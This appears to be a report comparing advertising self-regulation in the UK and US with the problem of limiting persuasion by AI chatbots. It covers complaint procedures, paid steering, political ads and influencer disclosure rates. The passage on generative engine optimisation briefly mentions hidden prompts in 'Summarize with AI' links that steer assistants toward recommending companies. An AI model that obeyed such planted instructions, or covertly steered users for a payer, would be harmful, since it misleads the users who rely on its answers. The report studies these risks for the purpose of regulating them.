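# What advertising self-regulation codes teach about enforcing limits on AI persuasion

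## How advertising is policed, and where AI persuasion enters

Under advertising self-regulation, the advertising industry writes rules for its own ads, pays for their enforcement and agrees to abide by the results, without the direct force of law. A standards body compares individual ads with an industry code and tells advertisers to change or withdraw the ones that break it. This body is the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) in the UK and the National Advertising Division (NAD) in the US. Both have spent more than fifty years deciding how far advertisers may go to persuade people, so they are an obvious place to look for lessons now that AI systems persuade people too.

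A standards body cannot fine anyone or take anyone to court. As a last resort, it can refer an advertiser who refuses to comply to a public authority, known as a legal backstop. For most British ads the backstop is Trading Standards, the local service that enforces consumer law. For American ads it is usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition.

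Co-regulation involves the public authority more closely than self-regulation does, with an industry body applying rules that the authority approves or backs. British television and radio ads are regulated this way. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has the legal duty to maintain broadcast standards, but since November 2004 it has contracted the daily work to the ASA while keeping the final say on major changes to the broadcast code, according to the ASA's *Self-regulation and co-regulation*. The two systems overlap, because newspaper, poster and online ads also have a legal authority behind them. They differ in that Ofcom delegated its own task of judging broadcast ads, while no public body delegated the judging of newspaper ads because none had been doing it.

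### Origins in Britain and the United States

The codes are older than either body. According to CAP's *History of self-regulation*, British poster companies began regulating themselves in the 1880s, and the Association of Publicity Clubs launched a first advertising code in 1925. In 1937 the International Chamber of Commerce, a federation of businesses, drew up an international code of advertising practice that many national systems have since used as a benchmark.

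The standard that ads should be legal, decent, honest and truthful recurs across the national systems. In a chapter of Sidley's *AI in Advertising* (2025), Konrad Shek defines a truthful ad as one whose factual assertions are accurate and verifiable, and an honest ad as one that creates no false impression through its claims or its presentation. An ad can therefore be dishonest even if every sentence in it is accurate.

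Britain's present system dates from 1961. Parliament had controlled television commercials since they began in 1955, but no such law covered print or posters. A government committee on consumer protection, under the barrister J. P. Molony, was looking into the gap. According to a UK government case study from about 2010, the industry needed consumers to trust ads and saw that failing to protect them might bring legislation. Advertisers, agencies and media owners therefore formed what is now the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), which wrote the first British Code of Advertising Practice. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) followed in 1962 as an independent supervisor. *The First Report of The Advertising Standards Authority* records that its council first met that September under Professor Sir Arnold Plant, with five members from advertising and five from outside. CAP still writes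 the codes and the ASA applies them.

Molony's committee rejected the idea of a British FTC in 1962, on the condition, as quoted by the ASA, that the new scheme worked satisfactorily and the authority at its top stayed independent. The industry came close to failing that test in 1974. At its annual conference that May, the consumer minister, Shirley Williams, told advertisers they could not be judge and jury of their own code. The Advertising Association's *Half a century of building more trust in advertising* acknowledges that the industry had to act fast to avoid statutory control. By January 1975 it had set up a new funding body and given outsiders a two-to-one majority on the ASA's council. The ASA relied on the industry's cooperation and the prospect of legislation for its first 26 years, until new regulations in 1988 let it refer persistent offenders to the Office of Fair Trading, whose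 role Trading Standards took over in 2013.

Self-regulation developed similarly in the United States. After the government established the FTC in 1914, advertisers urged self-regulation to fend it off, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Early Regulation of Advertising*. Pressure on advertisers returned in the late 1960s, when critics attacked the FTC for inaction and its new leaders began to process more cases and impose harsher penalties. In *U.S. Advertising Industry Organizes Self-Regulation*, Balasubramanian (2023) names Howard Bell, Victor Elting and Fred Baker of the American Advertising Federation as the main builders of the industry's response. Elting, the federation's chairman, proposed a two-tier structure modelled on the British one. On 18 May 1971 the industry set up the NAD to investigate ads and the National Advertising Review Board (NARB) to hear appeals in panels of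 five. The non-profit BBB National Programs now runs both.

Elting dropped one part of the British system, in which the industry itself punished offenders with measures ranging from confidential blacklisting to public exposure. He had wanted to include it, but under the Sherman Antitrust Act, sanctions by an industry body against a single firm would have been an unlawful restraint of trade. The American system has relied on the FTC for enforcement ever since.

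Industry leaders tend to give a gentler motive for self-regulation than fear of legislation. James Best, who chairs CAP, writes in ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* that the industry created the system so that people could trust its ads. Both motives can be real, and the ASA acknowledges that advertisers added their own rules partly to make further laws unnecessary. But the timing suggests that the threat of legislation mattered more, since the industry acted in 1961, 1971 and 1974 when a government committee, a regulator or a minister was visibly considering harsher measures. Scholars call this threat the "shadow of authority", and according to the UK government's *Designing self- and co-regulation initiatives*, it can lead firms both to start regulating themselves and to improve their existing schemes. An AI industry that expected no legislation would have less reason to copy advertising's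 system.

### One ad, from complaint to withdrawal

Suppose a company runs an online ad claiming that its shampoo is "clinically proven to halve hair loss in a month". The ASA's *Non-broadcast Complaint Handling Procedures*, revised in May 2026, describes the stages the ad would go through, and the ASA's *Complaints and investigations* summarises them.

Anyone who sees an ad can complain to the ASA free of charge, with a link and a screenshot, usually within three months of the ad's last appearance. A single complaint can be enough to open a case, and the ASA can also open one on its own initiative. A competitor may complain too, but must normally write to the advertiser first and allow five working days for a reply.

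Next, staff check that the ad falls within the code's remit and seems to break a rule. They then consider the harm, how the risk of acting compares with the risk of doing nothing, the likely effect of stepping in, and how much effort the problem deserves. For a minor breach, they may send only an advice notice, a letter that explains the rules without asking the company for any promise. For many larger breaches, the ASA prefers an informal investigation, in which the company agrees to amend or withdraw the ad, the ASA publishes the company's name, and the case closes without a ruling.

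If the shampoo company stands by its claim, the ASA opens a formal investigation, sends the company a summary of the complaint and asks for a written answer within seven working days. The case then depends on substantiation, the evidence an advertiser must hold before making a claim, so a trial the company commissions after the letter arrives is too late. The code requires documents for every claim that can be objectively proved. The ASA wants full copies of studies with the relevant sections highlighted, and an abstract is not usually enough.

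Staff write a draft recommendation to uphold the complaint, uphold it in part or reject it, and both sides normally have five working days to comment. The ASA Council, a jury of 12, two-thirds of whom have no background in advertising, then makes the decision. It considers the case on paper, without oral hearings, and can disagree with the staff.

If the Council upholds the complaint, the ASA publishes the ruling, usually within 14 days, and sends the company a notice asking it to confirm that it will amend or withdraw the ad. Either side has 21 days to request an independent review based on new evidence or a substantial flaw, but the ruling normally stands in the meantime. Compliance staff then check that the ad no longer appears. Most companies comply at this point or earlier. The ASA can refer a company that persistently refuses to Trading Standards.

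The ASA aims to resolve a formal case about a misleading claim within 115 working days, a little over five months, and an informal one within 35. The shampoo ad could keep running during the case, because the ASA orders an ad suspended before the ruling only in exceptional circumstances, chiefly where public harm is likely. Balasubramanian reports industry leaders' complaint about the American system that if an ad is planned to run for six months and the process takes as long, the order to stop may cost the advertiser nothing.

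The NAD follows much the same process. A challenger files a complaint, the advertiser responds with evidence, and the NAD decides. If the dispute is simple enough for its fast track, it decides within 20 business days. An advertiser who loses can appeal to the NARB. Taking part is voluntary, and under BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025), a decision against an advertiser is not a finding that it broke the law. But if an advertiser will not take part or will not comply, the NAD refers it to a government agency, typically the FTC, and issues a press release about it. According to BBB National Programs, the FTC gives these referrals priority.

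The shampoo case is about proof, but in many other cases the problem is that the audience cannot tell who is speaking or why. An endorsement is a message that an audience takes as the opinion of someone other than the advertiser, such as a dermatologist who recommends the shampoo in a video. A material connection is a tie between the endorser and the seller, such as payment or free goods, that could change how the audience weighs the endorsement.

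Native advertising is paid content built to look like the unpaid content around it. According to BBB National Programs' *50 Years of Advertising Industry Self-Regulation*, the term spread in the 2010s, after BuzzFeed began mixing ads in with its own lists and quizzes. The practice is far older. In December 1962, three months after its first meeting, the ASA called for an end to newspaper ads that "masquerade" as editorial or news.

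### Four kinds of persuasive AI output

Persuasive AI output is text, speech or images generated by an AI system that tend to change what a person believes, chooses or buys. The term covers four situations, and the complaint procedure fits some of them much better than others.

An ad shown beside a chatbot's answer is the easiest kind of AI advertising for a standards body to recognise. For example, someone who asks for help with a potluck dinner might see a sponsored listing for an enchilada kit below the tips. OpenAI began testing such ads in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February 2026, and by August it had launched them in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ASA and CAP apply their codes in full to ads placed in AI products. If someone complains with a screenshot of the ad, the ASA can write to the advertiser.

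In paid steering, an AI system's answer favours a product or a view because someone has paid for it. For example, a runner might ask which shoes suit flat feet, and the chatbot might put one brand first because the brand bought the position. If the recommendation isn't labelled as paid, the runner has no reason to complain. OpenAI promises that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers, which it calls "answer independence", but a user cannot check this from a single reply.

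AI can also make the ad itself. The shampoo company could generate a video of a dermatologist who does not exist, or imitate the face and voice of one who does, and run it on social media without using a chatbot. The codes already cover this, since CAP's rules hold an ad to the same standard whatever tools produced it, and an endorsement from an invented expert is plainly misleading. The strain on enforcement is likely to come from quantity, because ASA and CAP expect generative AI to allow more ads, each more closely tailored to the person who sees it.

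Unpaid persuasion is persuasion by an AI system that no outside party has paid for. For example, a student talks to a chatbot for an hour about whether to leave university and decides to leave, or a voter asks about a referendum and comes away with a different view. Such conversations may not involve a product at all. The complaint procedure would stop almost at once, because there is no advertiser to answer the ASA's letter. The only party that could answer is the company that built the chatbot, and advertising codes do not require it to hold evidence for whatever its system argues in a private conversation.

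## Which messages the rules cover

Advertising rules apply to messages with a commercial purpose. Standards bodies look for outward signs of that purpose, mainly that someone paid for the message to appear or that the seller controls its content. They seldom try to determine what the speaker intended.

### Payment and control

According to CAP's *Remit general*, the British code lists the kinds of communication it covers, with some definitions and exclusions, rather than defining advertising. Under CAP's *The UK Code of Non-broadcast Advertising and Direct & Promotional Marketing* (2010), a message usually comes within the rules in one of two ways. It may appear in paid space, such as a poster site, a banner ad, a paid search listing or a preferential position on a price comparison site. Or it may appear in unpaid space that the seller controls, such as the company's own website, if it is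 directly connected with supplying goods or services. An advertorial, which is an ad in the form of an article, is covered only if the marketer controls the content and the publisher runs it in return for payment or some other favour.

The code does not cover editorial content, natural search results, most press releases, private correspondence or live speech, including telephone calls. In doubtful cases, the ASA is more likely to apply the code if the message appeared in paid space.

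The code counts ideas and causes as products, so "commercial" is slightly too narrow a word for this test. Whether the code covers a message about a cause usually depends on payment. If a campaign group pays for a poster about animal testing, the code applies. It doesn't apply to the same message on the group's own website unless the message asks for donations.

American rules use the same signs but combine them differently. Under BBB National Programs' procedures, the NAD covers a message only if it is paid and commercial, the advertiser controls its content, it aims to make a sale or persuade people of the value of a company or product, and it reaches a substantial part of the country.

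The FTC can reach further because it enforces a statute against deceptive practices in commerce, whether or not anyone bought advertising space. With endorsements, it asks whether the praise is attributable to the seller. The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) give the example of a dog owner who posts online that a new food has made the dog's fur softer. The post is not an endorsement if the owner simply bought the food, or if the shop gave the owner a coupon for a free bag and nobody asked for a review. The same words would be an endorsement if the owner belonged to a programme whose members agree to review free products, or if the owner submitted the review to the manufacturer's website and the manufacturer featured it on the homepage.

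American regulators also have to respect the First Amendment, which protects commercial speech less strongly than other speech. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products Corp.* (1983), the Supreme Court considered whether a contraceptive maker's informational pamphlets were commercial speech. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case, Justice Thurgood Marshall identified three characteristics that together strongly supported treating them as commercial: the pamphlets were advertising, they referred to a specific product, and the sender had an economic motive.

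The British code places the main responsibility for an ad on marketers, but agencies and publishers also accept an obligation to follow it. The Federal Trade Commission can hold endorsers, ad agencies and review brokers liable as well as the seller, depending partly on what they knew or should have known. In one of its examples, a drug company pays a dermatologist to post that an acne treatment is "clinically proven". If the study the dermatologist read had disqualifying flaws, both the company and the dermatologist are liable, because an expert should have spotted them. If the study looked sound and the company had withheld a larger one that found no benefit, only the company is liable for the claim.

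### Applying the test to AI systems

A sponsored listing below a chatbot's answer easily meets the test, because an advertiser has paid for the space and supplied the message. The lawyers Farnham, Mason and Deamer (2026) conclude in *Advertising in ChatGPT* that a retailer that advertises there is ultimately responsible for complying with the British rules, though OpenAI is itself responsible for keeping ads distinct from answers.

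The rules do not clearly cover paid steering. Suppose a shoe brand pays a chatbot company for recommendations and the chatbot composes them. The brand has paid but has not controlled the wording, and both the NAD's definition of advertising and the British definition of an advertorial require control. The ASA could treat the recommendation like a paid search listing, which its code covers by name. British consumer law might also apply. Farnham and colleagues note that the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans using editorial content to promote a product without making clear that someone paid for the promotion. A court would still have to decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as editorial content.

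The harder case is generative engine optimisation, which means writing and placing web content so that AI systems will retrieve and repeat it. It grew out of search engine optimisation, which tries to move a page up a list of search results. Many chatbots now search the web when a user asks a question, select some pages and base their answer on them. A company that can influence which pages the chatbot selects may be able to influence the answer without paying the chatbot's provider.

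Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two kinds of text used in the practice. A "retrieval booster" helps the chatbot's search find the page. It is written to be as similar as possible, on average, to the questions people are likely to ask about a topic, and the optimiser produces many short variants, each closely matched to one possible question. A "ranking shifter" is text that, once the chatbot has retrieved it, raises the product's rank or exposure in the reply. Firms such as Profound and AirOps sell this as a service. According to Wen and colleagues, the industry uses language models to write both kinds of text, spreads the text across clients' websites and outside platforms such as Reddit, and repeatedly questions live AI systems to track how often those systems mention the brand.

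Suppose a chair manufacturer hires one of these firms, and a user then asks ChatGPT for the best office chair. Advertising rules cover some of the material behind the answer. The manufacturer's own product page falls under the British code. A paid Reddit post praising the chair would be an endorsement in the US, and the firm that arranged it could be liable as an intermediary. But the user may read only the answer. The manufacturer neither paid OpenAI for that answer nor controlled its wording, so it most resembles a natural search result, which the British code excludes.

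It is also hard to say when generative engine optimisation becomes wrong. Wen and colleagues do not consider it inherently harmful, and a company that publishes clearer facts about its chairs may improve an assistant's answer. They also cite much worse cases. Microsoft reported hidden prompts in "Summarize with AI" links, designed to steer assistants towards recommending particular companies. In a 2026 incident in China, AI systems allegedly recommended fictitious or low-quality products after similar manipulation. It is less clear how well ordinary commercial optimisation services work, because only one of the five academic studies that Wen and colleagues compare tested live AI systems.

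Unpaid persuasion falls outside the codes. ASA's *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* explains that the British code covers ads, not the products they advertise. The ASA can object to an ad implying that a chatbot replaces a qualified therapist, but it cannot rule on the advice the chatbot gives. Even if a chatbot's provider had something to sell, a private conversation looks more like a letter or a telephone call than a poster, and the code excludes letters and telephone calls.

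### Why Britain exempts political advertising

Rule 7.1 of the British code exempts claims whose principal function is to influence voters in an election or referendum, even when they appear in paid ads. According to ASA's *Political advertising*, the same test applies whether the advertiser is a party, a charity, a business or an individual, and it can apply before anyone has called an election. The exemption matters mainly for posters, newspapers and online ads, because the Communications Act 2003 bans political advertising on television and radio.

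Until 1999 the exemption was only partial. Political parties had to follow some rules, such as the one on offence, but not those on honesty. According to Marketing Week's *Why politicians are bringing the ad industry into disrepute* (1998), they did not have to prove their claims and could exaggerate with impunity. The justification was that voters, not a self-appointed regulator, should decide whether parties were telling the truth. The Advertising Association thought this arrangement discredited all advertising. In May 1998 its director-general, Andrew Brown, argued this to the Neill Committee, which advised the government on standards in public life.

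CAP wanted political ads either wholly inside the code or wholly outside it. ASA's *Most political players shun ad standards that big companies signup to* recalls that the Conservative and Labour parties would not agree to be covered, despite CAP's encouragement. CAP therefore excluded political advertising completely. ASA's *Why we don't regulate political ads* gives two further reasons. Campaigns are short, so many rulings would arrive after the vote, and a ruling for or against a party could damage the ASA's independence. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, CAP was also concerned about restraining freedom of speech. Lord Rodgers, then chair of the ASA, argued that open debate was the best remedy for misleading political ads.

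The Neill Committee recommended that the parties write their own code with the advertising industry's help, but they never did. In 2003 the Electoral Commission agreed that the ASA should not regulate political advertising. The ASA believes that political advertising should be regulated, but that a non-statutory body funded mainly by advertisers should not lead the work. The free-speech argument may have been sincere, but the parties' refusal would probably have been enough by itself to keep political advertising outside the ASA's rules, since self-regulation depends on the consent of those it covers.

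### Political ads in the EU and the US midterms

The EU regulates political advertising by law, through Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since 10 October 2025. The regulation requires a label on each political ad and a notice setting out, among other things, who sponsored it, how much they paid and which vote it concerns. It also limits the use of personal data to target people, but it does not require political claims to be true. Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU rather than comply.

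The regulation covers more than bought advertising space, but payment remains central to it. It applies to messages normally provided for payment, through in-house work or as part of a political advertising campaign. They must also come from a political actor, or be likely and designed to influence a vote or legislation. Opinions expressed in a personal capacity are excluded. A chatbot's unpaid answer about a referendum would probably be excluded too, unless a party or campaign had arranged it.

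In the US, the NAD does not handle political or issue advertising. Dale Leal (2026) reports in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that no federal rules govern AI in political ads. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

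*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group, had found 220 AI campaign videos by 11 October, and that more than 70% of them did not disclose that they contained AI. One, for the Texas Senate candidate Ken Paxton, showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a fabricated monologue about God and gender.

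The 70% figure counts ads without a disclosure, whether or not the law required one. More than 30 states had some law on AI-generated media in political ads by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), but many of these laws concern deepfakes, and some campaigns used AI only in place of stock footage. The true share may be higher than 70%. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the researchers found ads partly by searching for AI disclaimers, which makes ads without one easier to miss.

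Disclosing who paid for an ad may not tell viewers that its content is fabricated. In a video ad for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani stroll through a park and have a conversation about politics that never happened and makes both look bad. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reports that small text names Blakeman's campaign as the payer throughout, but that the ad never mentions AI, although New York law requires it to. The state Democratic Party had complained to the Board of Elections in August.

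### How far a chatbot can move voters

AI can be used for political persuasion without an ad. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked 2,306 Americans how they felt about the two main candidates in the 2024 presidential election. They then randomly assigned each person to talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and measured the person's preference again.

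On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of video ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. When Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

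These figures measure what people said in a survey, not how they voted. The participants had also agreed to have the conversation, whereas a campaign would first have to persuade voters to start one. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to take a side, so the experiment does not show that ordinary chatbots campaign for anyone. It does show that a short conversation can have a larger effect than the kind of message campaigns spend millions on. The EU's regulation could apply if a party paid for such a chatbot, but British advertising rules would not apply if the chatbot's own provider decided to favour a candidate without a client or payment.

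### Rules about the method of persuasion

Another approach is to regulate how a system persuades, regardless of who pays. Article 5 of the EU AI Act has done this since 2 February 2025. It bans certain manipulative uses of AI, with the heaviest fines in the Act, but only if every one of these conditions holds:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal techniques that people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
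- The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, a person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A distorting effect on behaviour is enough to meet the third condition, so a regulator would not have to prove that the company intended it. But the five conditions together are hard to meet. A companion chatbot that pretends to be in distress until a lonely user spends their savings on it might meet them all. A chatbot that talks a student out of university with accurate, relevant arguments would fail the second condition, even if the student later regretted leaving. A voter's change of mind is also hard to classify as "significant harm", which the European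 Commission's guidelines explain mainly in physical, psychological, financial and economic terms. According to the Act's recitals, ordinary, lawful advertising practices are not in themselves manipulative.

AI companies' own rules have a lower threshold. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, bars them from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. In the December 2025 version, prohibited steering includes psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selectively emphasising viewpoints. OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to erode civic participation.

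Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, is more specific about method. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude may change people's minds by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making sound arguments. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution also gives a test for manipulation. Claude is probably manipulating someone if it is influencing them in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, or that they would be upset to discover. Businesses that build products on Claude cannot instruct it to manipulate users against their interests.

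Both companies' rules apply without payment or proof of harm, so they cover the conversations that both advertising codes and Article 5 miss. But they are promises that each company wrote for itself and can change. The test in Anthropic's constitution covers Claude's own attempts to influence the person it is talking to, not whether Claude should help a user write a one-sided speech for someone else.

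### The free-speech case for a narrow scope

Widening the rules beyond commercial messages carries a serious risk that a government will use them against its critics. Checking whether an advertiser paid for a message does not require judging the opinion in it, but deciding whether an argument is manipulative takes more discretion, which a government could abuse. The British code addresses this risk by barring the ASA from using the rules to diminish free speech unjustifiably, and the ASA does not arbitrate between ideologies.

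American law gives a stronger reason for the same caution. Freedom Forum's *Commercial Speech and Truth in Advertising* explains that commercial speech receives weaker protection because it exists primarily for an economic purpose. A rule that also covered unpaid political or personal advice would lose that justification. The Supreme Court has also recognized listeners' interests, holding that consumers have a right to receive information such as the price of medicines. Someone who asks a chatbot for the best case against their own view may want the persuasion that a broad rule would discourage. Courts have not yet settled how far the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that its output was speech.

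One reply is that the boundary of commercial speech is already less clear than this argument requires. Nike argued that its public statements defending its labour practices had full First Amendment protection, but California's Supreme Court treated them as commercial speech. *Commercial Speech and the First Amendment in the 21st Century* uses the case to show how blurred the boundaries between kinds of speech are. A rule about method might sometimes be easier to apply than one about purpose. For example, a regulator can object to a chatbot that invents a quotation or hides an instruction from its user without having an opinion on immigration.

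A stronger reply is that Lord Rodgers's antidote, open debate, can correct a misleading political ad only if opponents know what the ad contains. Talarico could publish a response to Paxton's video because he had seen it. Candidates can't answer what a chatbot told a voter in private, and journalists can't compare it with what the chatbot told the voter's neighbour. This is a good reason to give outsiders some way to check how chatbots handle political questions, but a much weaker reason to restrict the arguments themselves. The chatbots in Lin and colleagues' experiment relied mostly on polite argument and factual claims. Some of those claims were inaccurate, but a ban on manipulation would still allow the honest ones.

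## The duty to disclose paid endorsements and how often it is obeyed

When a seller pays someone to praise its product, American, British and EU rules require somebody to tell the audience about the payment. Influencers often ignore these rules. Recent measurements of the share of paid posts with an adequate disclosure range from about one in eight to a little over half, depending on the platform and on how researchers count.

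### What the FTC requires

The American rules come from the FTC's Endorsement Guides, which the agency revised in 2023. The Guides explain how the FTC interprets the general ban on deceptive practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. They do not have the force of law, so in an enforcement case the FTC has to show that the conduct violated Section 5.

A message can be an endorsement without praising the product. In one of the Federal Trade Commission's examples, a company pays a well-known golfer to post a video of practice drives. The post is an endorsement if viewers can identify the brand of ball, even though the golfer never speaks. But two obviously fictional shoppers who discuss detergent in a television commercial are not endorsing it, because viewers wouldn't take their lines for a real person's opinion.

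An endorser must disclose a material connection with the seller when a "significant minority" of the audience does not understand or expect it. The connection can be payment, free products, a family tie or a job with the company. The Guides do not specify what percentage counts as a significant minority.

Whether an endorser must disclose payment depends on what the audience expects in that setting. A film star who says in a television commercial that a food tastes good does not have to disclose the fee, even if it is $1 million, because viewers assume there is one. A doctor in a television ad does not have to disclose an ordinary fee either, but must disclose a share of the sales. If the company pays the same doctor to post on social media, the doctor should disclose even an ordinary fee, because followers may mistake the post for independent professional advice. The endorser does not have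 to give the amount. According to FTC staff guidance, "paid" is enough whether the sum was $100 or $1,000.

The 2023 revision also defined a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure as one that is difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. The disclosure needs to take the same form as the endorsement, whether visual or spoken, and online it should be unavoidable. The official notice of the revision, the FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), records one commenter's objection that the online requirement was unlikely to benefit consumers, but the FTC kept the requirement.

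The requirement that disclosures be unavoidable rules out many of the places where influencers often put them. A note on a profile page does not count, because people who see a post may never visit the profile. Neither does a label that appears only after the reader clicks "more". Even a platform's own disclosure tool can fail, for example if it shows small white text on a pale background for five seconds. The FTC judges a disclosure from the perspective of the people the ad targets, so an ad aimed at speakers of another language needs a disclosure in that language.

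Several parties share the duty. The brand should tell its endorsers what to disclose, monitor what they post and act if they do not comply. These steps reduce the risk of FTC action but do not make the brand immune. Endorsers and agencies can be liable for a missing disclosure, just as they can for a false claim. Platforms have a much smaller part. According to the staff guidance, ultimate responsibility lies with the influencer and the brand, and the FTC usually focuses enforcement on advertisers and their agencies.

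### The British rule

The British code requires ads to be obviously identifiable as ads. The ASA applies this to an influencer's post if a brand has paid for it, in money, gifts, trips or products, and shares control over the content. The American rule does not depend on control, so if a toolmaker sends a woodworker a free lathe, hoping for a mention, the woodworker may have to disclose the gift.

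The ASA is stricter than the FTC about wording. FTC staff accept "Thanks XYZ for the free product" if the endorser received nothing else. The ASA's *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media* (2025) lists "gifted", "affiliate", "collab" and "brand ambassador" among the labels that the ASA has ruled inadequate. The ASA advises influencers to put "Ad" first and add any detail afterwards. An unlabelled ad is also likely to break British consumer law, and both the brand and the influencer can be responsible.

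### How many ads carry an adequate disclosure

The ASA's first measure of compliance, published in 2021, found that 122 British Instagram accounts had clearly disclosed 35% of their ads. In 2024 the ASA collected more than 50,000 pieces of content from 509 Instagram and TikTok accounts run by 390 influencers. Its main estimate comes from 212 of those accounts. It picked them at random from a database of British influencers, across follower bands starting at 50,000. In a sample of their content, the ASA identified 769 likely ads and judged 438 of them, or 57%, adequately disclosed. Another 9% had an inadequate label and 34% had no disclosure.

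The rise from 35% to 57% probably overstates the improvement. Critics of the first report pointed out that it covered accounts that had already attracted complaints, and such accounts tend to comply less. When the ASA monitored the same 122 accounts again in 2024, it found they had adequately disclosed 49% of their ads. Even this comparison is rough. For the first report, staff reviewed only Instagram Stories, which disappear after a day, and did so by hand. The second exercise added ordinary posts and videos and used an AI system to sort them.

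The 57% figure may be too high. The AI model discarded 1,715 of the 3,734 sampled items as unlikely to be advertising, and human experts reviewed only the rest. An ad label was one of the signs that content was advertising, so the process could more easily miss unlabelled ads. The ASA also gave influencers the benefit of the doubt where its earlier rulings did not settle the question.

A European check in early 2024 produced a much lower figure. According to the European Commission's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities*, regulators in 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland examined posts by 576 influencers. Of these influencers, 97% posted commercial content, but only 20% systematically disclosed it. The 20% is a share of influencers, whereas the ASA's figure is a share of ads. An influencer who labels nine ads out of ten would raise the ASA's average but might still fail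 the Commission's test.

Disclosure rates are lowest in affiliate marketing, in which a creator posts a personalised link and earns a commission when someone buys through it. In *An Empirical Study of Affiliate Marketing Disclosures on YouTube and Pinterest* (2018), Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty found a disclosure of any kind in 10.49% of YouTube videos and 7.03% of Pinterest posts with affiliate links.

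*Turning Trust to Transactions* (Sun, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) examined 2 million YouTube videos uploaded between 2015 and 2024. Earlier researchers had identified affiliate links mainly by their web addresses, which misses many shortened links. Sun and colleagues instead used an automated browser to click on the links and trace their redirects, and found affiliate links in 146,800 videos. They also trained a language model to find disclosures in the English-language descriptions and grade them on whether they explained the payment and made clear which links it applied to.

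Of the English-language videos with affiliate links, 54% had no disclosure and 12.2% clearly met the FTC's standard. Most of the others mentioned affiliate links without explaining that the creator earned money from them, or were vague about which links paid. Compliance improved over the decade, with the share of clearly compliant videos rising from 5.5% before 2018 to 14.5% afterwards.

These percentages cover only written disclosures, so a creator who mentioned the commission aloud could still count as non-compliant. Sun and colleagues argue that a written link needs a written disclosure, which fits the FTC's rule that a disclosure should match the form of the endorsement. But they were lenient about placement, because they checked the full description, including text that viewers see only after clicking "more".

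### Three cases about Kevin Hart

In February 2025 the NAD closed three linked cases that it had opened itself. One was against the comedian Kevin Hart, who has 177 million Instagram followers. The others were against two brands he promotes: JPMorgan Chase, which pays him to endorse its credit cards, and Fabletics, a sportswear company in which he owns a stake.

Kevin Hart's post for Chase contained a disclosure, "#chasepartner", but Instagram users had to click "more" to see it. His Fabletics posts often only tagged the brand, according to BBB National Programs' *In National Advertising Division Challenge, Kevin Hart Modifies Social Media Posts* (2025). A tag alone doesn't show that a brand paid the influencer, because people also tag brands that have never paid them.

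Hart and both companies argued that his followers probably knew about the relationships. He had been a public face of the bank for five years and had promoted Fabletics' menswear since its launch in 2020. The National Advertising Division's *Kevin Hart, Influencer* (2025) rejects this argument about Fabletics because a significant minority might not know. Some viewers might not follow sportswear or comedians, and others might not have seen the earlier promotions.

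Nobody had surveyed Hart's followers, so the NAD relied on its own judgement of what a reasonable consumer would expect. That is weak evidence for a claim about 177 million people. But an unnecessary label only adds a few characters to Hart's post, which is less harmful than letting some followers think he recommends a credit card without being paid.

Hart moved J.P. Morgan Chase's label above the "more" link and changed it to "#chase_partner". In the National Advertising Division's (NAD) *Advertising by J.P. Morgan Chase* (2025), the bank agreed to follow the recommendations but maintained that consumers already recognised the post as a paid ad. The revised Fabletics posts used "#FableticsPartner". The NAD accepted both labels, but the ASA has ruled "Partner" inadequate, so the corrected posts might well break the British code.

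The NAD brought similar groups of cases over posts for the fashion brands Skims and Revolve, this time also naming talent and marketing agencies. In the Skims cases, it found that the influencer Brittany Mahomes had not adequately disclosed her relationship with the brand, according to Kelley Drye's *NAD Decision Focuses On Influencer, In Addition To The Brand* (2025). BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 12 influencer cases from the NAD's own monitoring in 2025, more than for any other subject.

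### Why so many disclosures are missing

One explanation is that the duty falls on a huge number of people, many of them amateurs. Sun and colleagues found affiliate links on 36,800 channels. They had to study the FTC's enforcement records and policy documents to work out what it requires, and an ordinary creator is unlikely to do that.

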